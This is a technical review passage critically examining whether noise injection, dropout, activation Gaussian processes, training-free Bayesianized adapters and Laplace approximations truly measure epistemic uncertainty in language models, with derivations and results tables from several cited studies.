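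The score can even reflect the other models' ignorance. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, and adding disagreement with the weaker ones lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. A comparison by Tan and colleagues suggests that the benefit of using other models can also come from what those models know. They trained one classifier on the activations of the model that gave the answer and another on those of a second model reading it, then combined the two. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's activations no weight. Relying on a better-informed model in this way helps catch errors but does not measure how uncertain the first model's training left it. Superior knowledge does not fully explain the benefit, since checkers with only 3 billion parameters also helped,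 though less.

Hamidieh and colleagues also replaced the other developers' models with copies of the assessed model whose weights they perturbed with random noise. These copies share the assessed model's training data, as draws from a posterior would, but they improved the AUROC less overall than the other developers' models did.

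## Does noise added to activations stand in for uncertainty about the weights?

Perturbed copies of one model helped less than models from other developers, but they take almost no compute to make. One way to make them is to add random numbers to the network's activations while it generates an answer. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, argue that each noisy answer comes from a different plausible model. If so, disagreement between the answers would include the epistemic uncertainty that sampling from a single model leaves out.

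### Ten answers from ten altered models

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token position separately. The method adds noise to the MLP activations:

1. Draw a vector $\varepsilon$ of random numbers, each uniform between 0 and a chosen maximum $\alpha$.
2. Generate an answer at temperature 0.5, adding this same $\varepsilon$ in roughly the top third of the layers and at every token.
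3. Repeat with a new $\varepsilon$ each time until there are ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the final answers from their shares, as in the simpler version of semantic entropy, ignoring the reasoning before them.

The ten answers can run in parallel, each with its own noise, and Liu and colleagues noticed no slowdown.

The Bayesian argument concerns biases, the parameters that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Adding a constant vector to a block's output has the same effect as adding it to the block's biases. Since $\varepsilon$ stays fixed for a whole answer, each answer comes from one model with altered biases. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the method as sampling from a stand-in for the posterior, in which each of these biases lies between its trained value and that value plus $\alpha$, and every other parameter keeps its trained value.

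They extend the argument to weights, which multiply a layer's inputs. If every weight feeding a unit rises by the same small amount, the unit's weighted sum rises by that amount times the sum of the layer's inputs. This acts like a change in the unit's bias if the sum of the layer's inputs is similar for every input to the model. But a unit may have thousands of incoming weights, and the argument covers only the case where they all change by the same amount.

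Liu and colleagues justify the stand-in for the real posterior by reasoning that parameter distributions narrow as training data grow, and that language models have a great deal of training data. This is a reason to expect the real posterior to be narrow, but not to expect it to have the stand-in's shape. The stand-in makes every bias equally uncertain and puts the trained value at the edge of the plausible range. It also moves the biases of different layers together, because they share one draw of noise. Liu and colleagues share the draw because separate draws can partly cancel as a layer's output is added to those of earlier layers. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with separate draws and 0.827 with a shared one. This improvement is a good reason to share the noise when the aim is to catch errors, but it isn't evidence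 that the posterior has this shape.

### Larger gains on arithmetic than on trivia

The main experiment covered six models and three datasets. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions. Each cell gives the AUROC of answer entropy, first without noise and then with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
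| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise raised the AUROC in every case, by 0.02 to 0.07 on GSM8K and by 0.0002 to 0.019 on TriviaQA. Accuracy did not fall. Llama-2-7B solved 24.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems with noise and 23.6 per cent without it. Noise also improved other scores on TriviaQA, raising the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.757 to 0.772.

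This pattern counts slightly against the claim that noise captures missing knowledge. TriviaQA mostly tests whether a model has learned a fact, and noise helped least there. Liu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates over the many steps of a worked solution, whereas trivia answers are short. That is plausible, but any disturbance would have more chances to change a step in a longer solution. However, more training would also reduce arithmetic mistakes, so they can reflect epistemic uncertainty too.

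Some of the gain from noise may come from the choice of baseline. Sampling at temperature 0.5 suppresses variety, so anything that restores it could help. When Liu and colleagues varied the temperature for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K without noise, the AUROC stopped improving between 0.8 and 1. Adding noise at temperature 0.8 raised it further, so a higher temperature doesn't fully replace the noise.

The choice of $\alpha$ is a bigger problem for the Bayesian reading. Liu and colleagues picked it from six values between 0.01 and 0.11, using validation data for each pair of model and dataset. For Mistral-7B they chose 0.03 on GSM8K, 0.07 on CSQA and 0.01 on TriviaQA. A posterior depends on the model, its training data and the prior, so one model can't have three different posteriors for three sets of test questions. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires answers labelled right or wrong, even though the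 method involves no training.

With a single setting per model and noise proportional to the size of the activations, the AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K rose to 0.799, compared with 0.827 when $\alpha$ was tuned for each dataset. On TriviaQA, the single setting did almost as well as separate tuning. Tuning $\alpha$ for each dataset therefore accounted for a little under half of the gain on GSM8K.

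### What the spread measures

A short calculation shows what the noise responds to. Let $f(h)$ be the log-odds between two candidate answers when the activations are $h$. The log-odds are zero when the answers are equally likely and grow as the model favours the first. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which $f$ changes when activation $i$ changes. For small noise,

$$f(h+\varepsilon)\approx f(h)+\sum_i g_i\varepsilon_i.$$

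A number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\alpha$ has a variance of $\alpha^2/12$. The components of $\varepsilon$ are independent, so their contributions add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(h+\varepsilon)]\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{12}\sum_i g_i^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{12}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The variance is the chosen noise level times the squared length of the gradient $g$, so it measures how sensitive the output is to the activations. Liu and colleagues themselves call sampling for this purpose a kind of "sensitivity analysis". (Grünefeld and colleagues skip the sampling and use a gradient norm, taken with respect to the weights, as their score.)

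Only the variance of the noise appears in the formula, so the exact distribution should hardly matter. This fits their finding that AUROC changed by less than 0.002 at each of four noise levels when they replaced the uniform noise with bounded bell-shaped noise of the same mean and variance. The formula also suggests that separate draws may have done worse than shared noise partly because they were effectively weaker. When several layers share one draw, $g$ is the sum of their gradients. If ten layers had identical gradients, sharing would make the resulting variance ten times as large as it would be with separate draws of the same $\alpha$.

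Now compare this with a real posterior. If the posterior is narrow and has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same approximation gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[f]\approx g_\theta^\top\,\Sigma\,g_\theta,$$

where $g_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The matrix $\Sigma$ records what the training data left undecided. It is small for combinations of parameters that the data pin down and large for the rest. Noise injection replaces $\Sigma$ with a fixed pattern whose size is $\alpha^2/12$. The training data still affect the gradient, because they shaped the network, but nothing in the noise depends on how much of the data bore on the question.

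Liu and colleagues use the entropy of the answers as their score, so it also depends on how close the two candidates were before the noise was added. At their noise level for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, $\alpha=0.07$, the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of about 0.4 if the gradient has length 20. (This leaves out the noise's positive mean, which shifts the log-odds without spreading them.) At temperature zero the model always picks the more likely answer, so the answer changes only when noise reverses the sign of the log-odds.

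| Probability of the favoured answer without noise | Gradient length | Share of answers that change | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 50% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 16% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 20 | almost none | 0 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 3.5% | 0.22 |

The first row shows why the score from added noise does not measure ignorance alone. Suppose a model has learned that two drugs are equally good for a condition and gives each a probability of one half. Even the smallest noise makes the model choose between them at random with equal chance, so the score is as high as it can be for two answers. Turning off ordinary sampling removes one source of randomness, but the score is still sensitive to near-ties.

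This also affects how to read their comparison of the two methods. They scored every GSM8K problem once with noise at temperature zero, which they treat as epistemic, and once with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.5, which they treat as mainly aleatoric. The correlation between the scores was 0.58, which they call weak, and they conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty complement each other. But each score comes from only ten answers, and the resulting sampling error would keep the correlation below 1 even if both methods measured the same thing. The natural comparison is the correlation between two separate runs of ordinary sampling. Without it, we can tell from 0.58 that the scores overlap considerably, but not what accounts for the remaining difference.

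Changing the prompt can have a similar effect to changing the network. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783, nearly as much as adding noise did. Liu and colleagues classify the shuffling as aleatoric. But on GSM8K, shuffling had no effect and noise helped a lot, so the two are not interchangeable.

### Ten measurements or ten thousand

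The objection that fixed noise ignores the amount of data predates these methods and arose over dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Dropout is normally switched off after training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that if it is left on, the spread of outputs over several runs of the same input approximates posterior uncertainty. Ian Osband criticised this approach in a workshop paper the same year, subtitled "Bayes, bootstrap and the dangers of dropout". Liu and colleagues cite Osband's paper for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

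*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states the objection as a lemma. If a network is trained with a fixed dropout rate, copying every example in the dataset many times doesn't change the average loss at any setting of the parameters, so the best setting stays the same. The spread of outputs therefore doesn't change either, whereas a Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become far more certain.

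They concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since nobody collects data by copying it. But the same thing happens with new data. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of a quantity whose individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ measurements. We can compare that with adding noise of a fixed size, say 0.1, to the estimate, and with a one-parameter model trained with 10 per cent dropout, which outputs the sample average nine times out of ten and zero otherwise. If the sample average is 3, the standard deviations are as follows.

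| Measurements | Posterior | Fixed noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

From 10 measurements to 10,000, the posterior's standard deviation falls by a factor of about 32, while those of the two substitutes stay the same, so both fail the data test. The fixed noise is about three times too small with 10 measurements and ten times too large with 10,000.

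The rows of the table can also stand for two facts in a single model, one that appeared in 10 training documents and another that appeared in 10,000. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should rank the rare fact as more uncertain. This ranking matters even though a finished language model has only one training set, so nobody needs its score to shrink, and AUROC would ignore rescaling all the scores. The noise is equally large for both facts, so any difference in their scores has to come from how the trained network responds to the noise.

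### Can the noise be fitted, and does fragility track ignorance?

The noise level can instead be chosen from the data. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) adjusts the dropout rate during training with the same gradient methods that adjust the weights, and examines how the uncertainty estimates behave as the amount of data grows. The lemma as stated does not apply to this method, because the rate is no longer fixed. Osband and colleagues accept that adjusting the rate improves the approximation, but point out that this does not guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

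The reply is less useful for a finished language model. Tuning the rate this way needs the training data and a training run, which post hoc methods are meant to avoid. Liu and colleagues choose the value of $\alpha$ that best separates right from wrong answers on a validation set, and that value needn't match the width of the posterior. Even a perfectly fitted overall noise level would be a single number, so it could reflect how much data the model saw in total, but not that one fact appeared a thousand times as often as another.

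A second reply is that sensitivity to noise may indicate ignorance well enough. If a fact appeared many times in the training data in different wordings, training has repeatedly pushed the model towards the same answer, and a small disturbance is unlikely to change it. An answer based on weak associations should be easier to change. When noise was the only source of randomness, Llama-2-7B's answers did vary more on the problems it got wrong. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work on classifiers, which found that inputs from unfamiliar classes tend to lie near the boundary between categories, where small changes alter the prediction.

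This is the best argument for the method, and it would explain why noise improved the AUROC so consistently. But it relies on a correlation that should fail in predictable cases. An error that the training text repeats many times can be as stable under noise as a fact, and noise can change the answer to a question with two well-known answers as easily as the answer to an unfamiliar question. A long calculation also gives noise more chances to change the result than a short one, even if the model understands both equally well. A more direct test would take facts that appear at different frequencies in a model's training text, match them on the model's original confidence, and check whether noise disrupts the rarer ones more.

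### Noise in other parts of the network

Other researchers perturb weights instead of activations, which seems closer to sampling from a posterior. In *Token-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the weight matrices in the attention layers. To limit computation, they use low-rank noise, which changes a layer's output in only a few directions, and they choose the directions that the original matrix amplifies most. The unperturbed model writes the answer, and the perturbed versions then produce a set of probabilities for each token. From these probabilities, they compute the total, aleatoric and epistemic terms of the entropy decomposition and average them over the answer. They report that the epistemic term identified incorrect solutions better than the baselines on three sets of maths problems.

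The epistemic term uses the standard formula, but the distribution behind it is Gaussian noise of a chosen strength $\sigma$. If a layer receives activations $h$, the noise in its weights adds a random amount with variance $\sigma^2\lVert h\rVert^2$ to the output in each chosen direction. This variance depends on the input only through the length of $h$. Language models rescale their activations before each attention block, which keeps these lengths similar, so the weight noise behaves much like activation noise of nearly constant size. Zhang and colleagues note that unlimited data would remove the uncertainty about the parameters, but in their method it would remain because $\sigma$ doesn't depend on the data.

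Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, make a more modest claim. Their method, B-Trans, adds a random Gaussian offset after the normalization layers, which rescale activations, and keeps the offset fixed for a whole answer. They aim for more varied answers and describe the Bayesian language as motivation rather than a claim of exact inference. They write that the real posterior is much wider in some directions than in others, but that its shape can't be properly estimated at answering time without training data or gradients, so they use noise of equal width in every direction as a practical compromise. Their results support drawing the noise once per answer, as Liu and colleagues do. With Qwen3-1.7B on a set of competition maths problems, accuracy was 46.4 per cent with one draw per answer and 40.2 per cent with a new draw for every token.

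*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller BERT-type models, which classify text instead of generating it. The method leaves dropout on, measures how much each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the start of the network) varies between runs, and reduces the attention scores of tokens that vary a lot. This lowered the average calibration error over three tasks from 0.107 to 0.096. Temperature scaling, which only adjusts the final confidence, did better on data like the training data.

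Hossain and colleagues call the variation of the embeddings a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. But at their dropout rate of 10 per cent, each number in an embedding has a standard deviation of about one third of its absolute value, so a token's score is, apart from sampling error, about one third of the average absolute value of the numbers in its embedding. That may be a useful signal for adjusting attention, but it is at best indirectly connected with what the model has learned about the token. Dropout is also risky in models that were not trained with it. When Liu and colleagues randomly dropped 1 per cent of the outputs of the higher MLP layers in a language model, its accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.1 to 67.5 per cent.

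Lee and Har (2026) applied the same idea to robots in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They compared the movements proposed by the original model and four copies with low-rank weight noise, and treated disagreement as a warning of failure. Because some of these models use random numbers to generate movements, Lee and Har gave every copy the same ones, so all the disagreement came from the weights. Over 6,000 simulated runs with altered positions, scenes or objects, the average AUROC for detecting failures was 0.866, compared with 0.814 for repeated sampling from the unaltered model. Weight noise did better in all 12 groups of tasks. In a trial where a real robot had to pick up a black cup after training with a green one, weight noise had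 an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a detector that looked for unfamiliar internal representations.

Lee and Har's results are also relevant to the arbitrariness test. When noise is small, changing its strength only rescales the variances, which is harmless, but this is no longer true when noise is stronger. In only 30 runs on the real robot, the AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 for strengths from 0.05 to 0.15, then fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing, at a strength of 0.3. In simulation, the best strength was 0.6 for one model and 0.05 for another, so a setting that works for one model may be far too strong for the next. Lee and Har, like Liu and colleagues, needed examples of success and failure to find a good value. Other methods avoid this search by calculating the width of the noise from a reference dataset.

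## Do variances computed from a dataset measure ignorance or differences between inputs?

One can compute a variance for every unit in a trained model by running a few thousand texts through it and recording the activations. These variances measure differences between texts, because all the activations come from one model. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how much the plausible models differ on a single text, so the variances don't measure it, even though computing them from data looks more principled than picking a noise level by hand.

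### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose one unit's activation has a standard deviation of 2 over 10,000 inputs. We know each of these values exactly, since running the same text through the model again gives the same activation. But we are still uncertain about the unit's average activation over all texts of that kind. Our estimate of that average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.02$. If we double the sample to 20,000 inputs, the standard deviation stays at about 2, but the standard error falls to 0.014.

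The same contrast applies to a network's parameters. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the unit's activation on input $x$ in a model with parameters $\theta$. The between-input variance, $\mathrm{Var}_x[h_\theta(x)]$, is taken over inputs with the model fixed, and the posterior variance, $\mathrm{Var}_\theta[h_\theta(x)]$, is taken over models with the input fixed. The table shows made-up activations for three inputs under three plausible models.

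| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Model C | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The between-input variance runs along a row, and for Model A it is 2.7. The posterior variance runs down a column, and it is 0 for the first two inputs and 6 for the third. Someone who has only Model A has only the first row. Running more inputs through the model makes the row longer, but it never shows that the third activation is the doubtful one. (In practice, researchers compare the outputs of different models, because the units of separately trained networks don't correspond to one another.)

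In simple models, the posterior variance halves when the data double. Rosso and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, confirmed that a neural network approaches this trend when it is approximated as a linear function of its weights. Real networks may not follow the trend. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that the usual proof fails for real networks, partly because many weight settings compute the same function. They trained small character-level language models from different random starting points and found that the disagreement between the models changed little beyond about 25 bytes of training text per parameter.

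A score that stays flat as general training text accumulates has therefore not clearly failed the data test. A more informative test is whether the score for a particular subject falls when the model trains on more material about that subject. The disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured still varied by subject, and among larger public models it was higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical notation than on web text.

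### Uncertainty about a function that everyone knows

The method of Bergna and colleagues, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), uses a dataset to attach a variance to each activation. A unit in a network first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and then applies a fixed activation function $\phi$ to it. One common choice of $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. GAPA treats $\phi$ as if it were unknown, and models it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which each observed value narrows the plausible range nearby. The procedure has four steps:

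1. Run a reference dataset through the network and store the vectors of pre-activations at a chosen layer. For the language model Llama-3.2-3B, Bergna and colleagues stored about 12 million of them from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Group the stored vectors into clusters and keep only the cluster centres.
3. For a new input with pre-activation vector $z^*$, find the nearest centres, usually 50, and compute a variance for each unit from their distances.
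4. Carry the variances forward through the remaining layers to the output, and compute the mutual information there.

The variance of unit $i$ in step 3 is

$$\sigma_i^2(z^*)=c_i^2-\mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains the similarity of $z^*$ to each centre, the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ contains the similarities between centres, and $\sigma_n^2$ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. The similarity of two vectors is $c_i^2\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, so it falls with distance. Bergna and colleagues set the scale $c_i$ to the standard deviation of the unit's pre-activation over the dataset, and the length $\ell$ to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the dataset.

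If we ignore the tiny constant, the formula for a single centre at distance $r$ reduces to $c_i^2(1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2})$. If the unit's standard deviation $c_i$ is 2, the variance is 0 at the centre, 2.5 at distance $\ell$ and 3.9 at distance $2\ell$. It never exceeds 4, the between-input variance from the start of this section.

A between-input variance is sometimes the right measure of ignorance. If we know only that people's heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, then 7 centimetres is a fair statement of our uncertainty about a stranger's height. Once we measure the stranger, it no longer is. GAPA's variance likewise doesn't measure ignorance of $\phi(z^*)$, because the network computes that value exactly, however far $z^*$ lies from the stored vectors.

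The construction relies on this. Bergna and colleagues want to keep the network's predictions unchanged, so they use $\phi$ as the Gaussian process's prior guess and then supply the true values of $\phi$ at the centres as observations. The guess always matches the observations, so the average never changes. A statistician would normally choose the constants $c_i$ to make the observations as probable as possible, but because the match is exact, that would set them to zero and the variance would vanish everywhere. To avoid this, Bergna and colleagues fix the constants from activation statistics, arguing that this needs no labels or further training and works for any task.

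*Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) presents an earlier version of the method, which gives each unit in the first layer its own one-dimensional Gaussian process, and calls the result a "rigorous" epistemic estimate. The Gaussian process algebra is rigorous, but it quantifies uncertainty about $\phi$, which we have no reason to doubt.

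A better defence of GAPA is that the uncertainty is about the later layers. Training adjusted those layers only on the activations the training data produced, so their behaviour on very different activations is largely accidental. On this reading, distance from the stored vectors is a proxy for lack of training. This is reasonable when the stored vectors come from the model's own training data, as they did for the small image classifiers Bergna and colleagues tested. It is much weaker for Llama, whose training data went far beyond WikiText-103. Bergna and colleagues concede that the web text they used as unfamiliar input was probably familiar to Llama.

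### More stored data or more training?

Bergna and colleagues prove that, with the constants held fixed, adding points to the set that GAPA's Gaussian process uses never raises the variance. GAPA therefore appears to pass the data test, but these points are stored inputs, and storing an input doesn't train the model.

If a developer adds 10,000 cancer research papers to the stored data without training the model on them, the variance for questions about cancer will tend to fall, although the model knows no more than before. If the developer instead trains the model on the papers without storing them, the model learns a great deal, but the variance won't necessarily fall, because retraining may move the activations closer to the stored centres or farther away.

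The variance also depends little on how often something occurred. A single stored input that matches the new one reduces the variance to about $\sigma_n^2$, which is close to zero. Ten thousand matches would reduce it further, but only by a negligible amount compared with the maximum of 4. A fact from one document would therefore look almost as well known as a fact from 10,000 documents, provided that both were in the stored data. Clustering loses more of the information about frequency, because a cluster centre does not include the number of inputs it represents.

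Recomputing the constants can even make added data raise the uncertainty estimate instead of lowering it. If the new texts are more varied than the old ones, a unit's standard deviation might rise from 2 to 3. The maximum variance then rises from 4 to 9, so inputs far from all the centres look more uncertain.

### How much noise can the weights take?

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a dataset to choose the size of random noise in the weights. Their method applies to low-rank adapters, which are a cheap way of fine-tuning. The original weight matrix stays frozen, and training adds to it the product $BA$ of two much smaller matrices. The method turns a trained adapter into a distribution over adapters:

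1. Take 500 inputs, called the anchor dataset, and label them with the model's own answers. Measure the model's loss on them, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to those labels.
2. Rewrite $BA$ as an equal product $B'A'$ in which the columns of $B'$ are perpendicular. Their lengths are $d_1, d_2, \ldots$
3. Add Gaussian noise to $A'$, with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$ in row $i$. Dividing by $d_i$ makes the noise in the full weight matrix equally large in every direction that the adapter can reach.
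4. Measure the loss again. If it has changed by less than 0.3 per cent, try a larger $\sigma$, and otherwise a smaller one. Five rounds of halving the search range, which starts at 0.001 to 0.015, settle the value.
5. To answer a question, draw ten noisy adapters and average their predictions.

This search finds the largest noise that hardly disturbs the model, whether or not the model's answers are right. It therefore needs no answers marked right or wrong, unlike the noise methods from Liu and colleagues and from Lee and Har.

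Shi and colleagues support the method with an equivalence theorem. It concerns variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by choosing the best member of a simple family of distributions. Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the expected loss with noise of size $\sigma$, $q_\sigma$ the resulting distribution over weights and $P$ the prior. Generalised variational inference minimises

$$\ell(\sigma)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\sigma\|P),$$

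where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prior. The theorem has three main conditions. The loss must be a convex function of $\sigma$ (one that curves upwards) between zero and some limit. The prior must be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, equally wide in every direction, with a standard deviation above that limit. And the noise must have the form described in step 3. Then for every positive $\lambda$ there is some tolerance for which the largest acceptable $\sigma$ is also the one that minimises this expression. When $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the number of examples, the expression is that of ordinary variational inference.

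The conditions are mild, apart from a prior centred on the result of training, which is an odd thing to assume before seeing the data. The bigger problem is which tolerance to use. Suppose that the loss rises by $\tfrac12 a\sigma^2$ for small noise, where $a$ is the total curvature over the $k$ noisy weights. With a wide prior, the KL term is $-k\log\sigma$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

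$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lambda k}{a},\qquad\text{where the loss has risen by }\frac{\lambda k}{2}.$$

In ordinary variational inference with $N$ examples, $\lambda=1/N$. The variance is then $k/(aN)$ and the matching tolerance is $k/(2N)$, so both should halve when $N$ doubles. Shi and colleagues instead fix the tolerance at 0.3 per cent of the original loss. If we call that amount $\epsilon$, the variance is $2\epsilon/a$, a formula that doesn't include $N$. The theorem guarantees that a suitable tolerance exists, but using a fixed percentage of the loss doesn't produce it.

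Their own results illustrate this. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on a small and a medium portion of Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what a missing word refers to. They used ordinary training, training that also penalises large weights, and BLoB, a Bayesian method from which they kept only the average weights. They then reported the noise that the search selected.

| Adapter | $\sigma$ with 640 training examples | $\sigma$ with 2,258 training examples | Change |
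|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00450 | 0.00435 | −3% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 0.00450 | 0.00421 | −6% |
| BLoB average | 0.00581 | 0.00625 | +8% |

If the variance were inversely proportional to the amount of data, $\sigma$ would fall by 47 per cent. None of the three changes is larger than the final step of the search, about 0.0004. A fixed tolerance would produce this result, but the comparison isn't decisive by itself, because adapters trained on different amounts of data can also differ in curvature.

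Changing the anchor dataset had little effect either. Shi and colleagues varied its size from 100 to 2,000 inputs on one task and found no clear trend in the results. Anchor inputs from the test set worked about as well as those from the training set. This shows that the anchor dataset is like the sample used to calculate a standard deviation, where more inputs make the estimate steadier but not smaller.

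Shi and colleagues also plot the method's uncertainty on a toy problem, in which a small network fits 20 noisy points from the curve $y=x^3$ with $x$ between −4 and 4. With a suitable $\sigma$, the uncertainty is low where there are many points and grows outside the range. But equal noise in the weights can produce this pattern without any information about where the data were. For example, if a straight line has noise of size $\sigma$ in both its slope and its intercept, the variance of its prediction is $\sigma^2(1+x^2)$, which is always smallest at $x=0$. If the data lay between 10 and 12, a Bayesian would be most certain near 11, but the line's variance would still be smallest at zero. Because the toy data are centred on zero, they can't show whether the pattern comes from the data or only from the equal noise.

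The method does improve calibration. On six common-sense reasoning tasks combined, the average gap between Llama-3.1-8B's confidence and its accuracy fell from 4.74 to 1.05 percentage points, while its accuracy hardly changed (86.7 to 86.5 per cent). For an adapter trained on elementary science questions and tested on college chemistry, the gap fell from 32 to 15 points. Fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and averaging over noisy copies makes their predictions less extreme, which would improve calibration whether or not the noise had the shape and size of a posterior.

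### Estimating the posterior from someone else's data

The Laplace approximation, the classical way to get a posterior from a trained model, does produce a standard error. It starts from the curvature of the total loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Every training example adds to the curvature, and the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of this curvature. In the example at the start of this section, each measurement has a standard deviation of 2, so it adds $1/2^2=0.25$ to the curvature for the average. Ten thousand measurements add 2,500, and the inverse is 0.0004, the square of the standard error of 0.02.

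However, the curvature has to come from the training data, which developers of large language models seldom release. A workaround is to compute it from a substitute corpus that probably resembles the training data. The size of this corpus affects the overall scale of the variances, which doesn't matter for ranking. Its content matters more, because a parameter that the model hardly uses on the substitute texts gets a low curvature and a large variance, even if the real training data determined it well.

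Grünefeld and colleagues compare this error with that of a much cruder choice, the identity matrix, which gives every parameter the same variance and is the assumption behind their gradient-norm score. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the prediction changes with parameter $i$, and $\hat\Sigma_{ii}$ the variance estimated from the substitute. If one ignores correlations between parameters in both cases, the remaining errors are

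$$\sum_i g_i^2(\Sigma_{ii}-\hat\Sigma_{ii})\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i g_i^2(\Sigma_{ii}-1).$$

Either sum can be larger. But the substitute's error, unlike the identity matrix's, depends on which texts the substitute happens to contain, so it can favour one subject over another.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested this on three problems in which a network with 1,185 parameters assigns points on a plane to one of two classes. One of them is XOR, where diagonally opposite quarters belong to the same class. The problems are symmetric, so the average uncertainty should be about equal in the top and bottom halves of the plane. They estimated the curvature once from the top half of the training points and once from the bottom half. The table shows the average uncertainty in the top half divided by that in the bottom half.

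| Problem | Identity matrix | Top-half data | Bottom-half data | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | 0.93 | 0.21 | 4.56 | −1.0 |
| XOR | 1.45 | 0.62 | 4.39 | −2.5 |
| Concentric rings | 1.06 | 0.05 | 19.10 | −2.8 |

Each estimate made the half without data look more uncertain. Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. Here it compares the logarithm of the ratio between the two uncertainty estimates across the two halves of the plane, so the value for XOR means that the average log ratio differed by 2.5 standard deviations between the halves. The identity matrix came closest to symmetry on all three problems, but on XOR it was only slightly closer than the top-half estimate, with a ratio of 1.45 compared with 0.62 (equivalent to 1.61 when inverted).

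The second test used the newsgroup classifier that illustrated the arbitrariness test. Grünefeld and colleagues had fine-tuned it on all 20 newsgroups, so they could compute a reference covariance from all the topic groups together. They used only the final layer's 15,380 parameters and estimated the curvature from 200 posts at a time. For 200 test posts, they compared each estimate's uncertainty ranking with the reference ranking. They also divided each topic's average uncertainty by its reference value and measured how much this ratio varied between topics, relative to its mean. A value of zero would mean that the estimate differs from the reference by the same factor for every topic.

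| Source of the covariance | Rank correlation with the reference | Variation between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of all topics | 0.984 | 0.13 |
| Identity matrix | 0.979 | 0.21 |
| Science | 0.962 | 0.33 |
| Recreation | 0.946 | 0.40 |
| Computers | 0.928 | 0.60 |
| Politics and religion | 0.920 | 0.57 |

With posts on politics and religion as the substitute, the ratio for computer posts was almost six times the ratio for posts on politics and religion. Most combinations of two or three topic groups still distorted the scores more than the identity matrix did, and one combination of three had a variation of 0.54. Someone without the training data couldn't have known in advance which combinations were safe.

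However, the harm to the overall ranking was modest. Even the worst substitute had a correlation of 0.92, because all the estimates share the same gradients. The set-up may also have favoured the identity matrix, since the reference itself may have been close to it. The calculation included a prior that gives every parameter the same variance, and 200 posts probably constrained only a small part of the 15,380 parameters.

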